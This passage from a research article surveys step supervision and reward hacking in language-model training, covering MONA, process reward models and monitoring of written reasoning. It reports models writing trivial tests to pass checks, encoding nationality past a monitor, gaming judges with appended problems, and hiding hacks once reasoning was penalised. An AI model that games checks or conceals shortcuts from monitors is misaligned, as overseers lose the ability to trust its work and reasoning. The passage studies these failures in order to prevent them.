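*Let's Verify Step by Step* calls step supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcomes are only a proxy for good behavior. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* warns that outcome supervision may reward an unaligned process. Step labels also gave more accurate results in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, so the paper describes a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method performed better. However, the study used the labels only to choose among finished solutions, so it did not test whether they prevent cheating.

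Adding step scores to an outcome reward may not be enough. If an annotator's label subtracts 0.3 from the reward for editing the tests, the edit still earns 0.55 − 0.30 = +0.25. The penalty has to exceed 0.55 before the student stops gaining from the edit, and it applies only if the annotator notices the edit.

### How MONA replaces the value of later states

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose stopping later rewards from influencing earlier steps. The name of their method, developed at Google DeepMind, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action a that maximizes

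r(s, a) + E[V(next state)],

where r is the immediate reward. MONA favors the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must not base the approval on what actually happened afterward. MONA therefore removes the very quantity that a critic estimates and replaces it with a forecast.

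MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn an undeserved reward that no single step would earn. An overseer may approve of each step without recognizing the plan. MONA trains the student on each step using only that step's reward and approval, so the student has no incentive to use one step to prepare for the next.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same expected output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate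 set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Plots of ten runs of each method show this pattern.

In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary student scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor almost never penalized it. In one example, its summary described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the stated nationality sharply reduced the ordinary student's score. The MONA student scored about as well as possible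 without nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its score.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in, so an agent that first covered the camera could score twice. Agents that optimized over a long enough horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

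These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, but not for how often it would matter in practice. The researchers designed each setting to contain a hack, and the two settings that used language models had only two steps. The researchers also told the coding model to write incorrect solutions at first, to leave room for improvement.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the student could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. If editing a test file brings an immediate reward, MONA discourages the edit only if the overseer's disapproval outweighs that reward. MONA may also prevent a student from learning good strategies that its overseer cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using it for the systems of early 2025 and recommended closer monitoring instead.

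### Approval that depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues specifically exclude several automatic ways of labeling steps, including Math-Shepherd's, because such labels pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

An experiment in the loan setting supports this restriction. The researchers scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the decision maker finish the task and using the resulting reward as the approval. The student learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the frozen model's decision. This approval is a Monte Carlo estimate of value under another policy. An outcome-trained critic in the same role would probably bring hacking back too, since it would learn to predict the same kind of reward.

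Value estimates can still be useful if they come from a policy that behaves as intended. In the grid, the approval was the value function of such a policy, and good results were still possible with noise added to it. MONA can also use a critic, but only as a baseline for the immediate reward and approval. Farquhar and colleagues trained a value estimator in their coding experiments.

### How students game step scores

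Most step scores used in training come from learned judges, and the model being trained can exploit the judges' mistakes. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) gives an example of a process reward model assigning 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on AIME 2024 problems with a process reward model's scores as its only reward. They tried two reward models:

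| Reward model | What it estimates | Score during training | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5B | Chance of success | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | At most 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7B | Whether each step is correct | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The Qwen judge, the smaller of the two models that Zhang and colleagues released, did well on ProcessBench. But when its scores were used as the reward, the student ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so it received the maximum score. A model can be good at finding errors in ordinary solutions and still be a poor reward, because training pushes the student toward unusual text that the judge scores too highly.

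The Skywork result shows that estimating value instead of correctness does not solve the problem. Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the trained student's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained student. They attribute this drop, 43% of the total gain, to style. The remaining 57% survived rephrasing, but this doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because the student still got almost every problem wrong. AIME is also very hard for a model of this size, so accuracy might have stayed low with outcome rewards too. The stronger evidence of gaming is that the scores rose so much while accuracy stayed low.

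Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found three other exploits when they trained a 7-billion-parameter student on a judge's scores:

- **Appended problems:** The student added an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer, and the judge scored that one instead.
- **Extra steps:** When the reward included the share of correct steps, the student split simple operations into many small ones.
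- **Merged steps:** When the reward divided credit by the number of steps, the student put its whole solution into one step.

Rahman and colleagues blocked the exploits they knew about. They allowed only one answer, with nothing after it, and used the judge's final verdict instead of adding up step scores. The student then averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when it was rewarded for matching the reference answer. A learned judge can therefore provide a better reward than an answer checker, at least where the trainer has found and blocked the exploits.

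### What λ protects against

Unlike the reward models in these experiments, which set the student's objective, a critic at λ = 1 serves only as a baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues stress that it therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. The critic adds no new target to exploit, because the student cannot increase its expected reward by writing text that the critic overrates.

This protection weakens at lower λ. Suppose the critic overrates a program by 0.2 once it contains a neatly written comment, although comments have no effect on the tests. If the error lasts for m steps and then disappears, the comment earns

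0.2 × (1 − λᵐ).

At λ = 1, the comment gets no net credit from the critic's error. At λ = 0, it gets the full +0.20, and the critic's later correction lowers the credit for a different step, so the student still learns to write comments. With λ = 0.95, the comment gets about +0.13 if the error lasts 20 steps and almost +0.20 if it lasts 100. A λ close to 1 therefore gives little protection against lasting errors when every token is a step.

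Two things make a critic harder to exploit than a frozen reward model, even at λ = 0. The last step's credit includes the real reward, so a student that failed by writing only an empty sentence would receive negative credit. The trainer also keeps fitting the critic to new outcomes, which should reduce the critic's preference for comments once many commented programs have failed. AC2 has less of this protection because it leaves many attempts unfinished.

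None of this protects against a faulty checker. In the coding example, the reward favors editing the tests, so credit that is unbiased with respect to that reward favors it too.

### Pressure on written reasoning

Scoring what a model writes can also teach it to stop mentioning a fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned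 hacks roughly quadrupled.

This was one small run that wasn't part of training any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Hidden shortcuts can have other causes. In MONA's loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary student still encoded nationality without naming it, probably because the model already tended not to mention it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies cases where a model's written reasoning looks plausible but conceals the shortcut behind its answer. Monitors that read only the reasoning can miss these shortcuts.

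The Google result weakens the case for using step labels on reasoning as oversight. A student penalized for writing "I will change the tests" might stop changing them or only stop saying so. Labels on actions, such as which files the student changed, are harder to evade through wording.

A critic also scores prefixes that contain reasoning, but its effect depends on the reward. If the reward is based only on test results and the student always makes the edit after announcing it, the announcement raises the value from 0.40 to 0.95. The resulting credit of +0.55 encourages the student to state its plan openly. If a monitor instead fails every attempt that contains the announcement, the announcement gets −0.40 while a silent edit still gets +0.55. The penalty would then fall on the exact sentence that revealed the shortcut, which could teach concealment faster than a penalty spread over the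 whole attempt.

At low λ, a critic might also penalize such sentences when the reward does not, for example if it initially predicts failure whenever cheating is mentioned. The Google run did not test credit from a critic, so we don't know whether this happens in practice. Researchers could find out by training students with the same flawed reward at several values of λ, with and without a monitor that reads the reasoning, and counting how many shortcuts each student takes without mentioning them.
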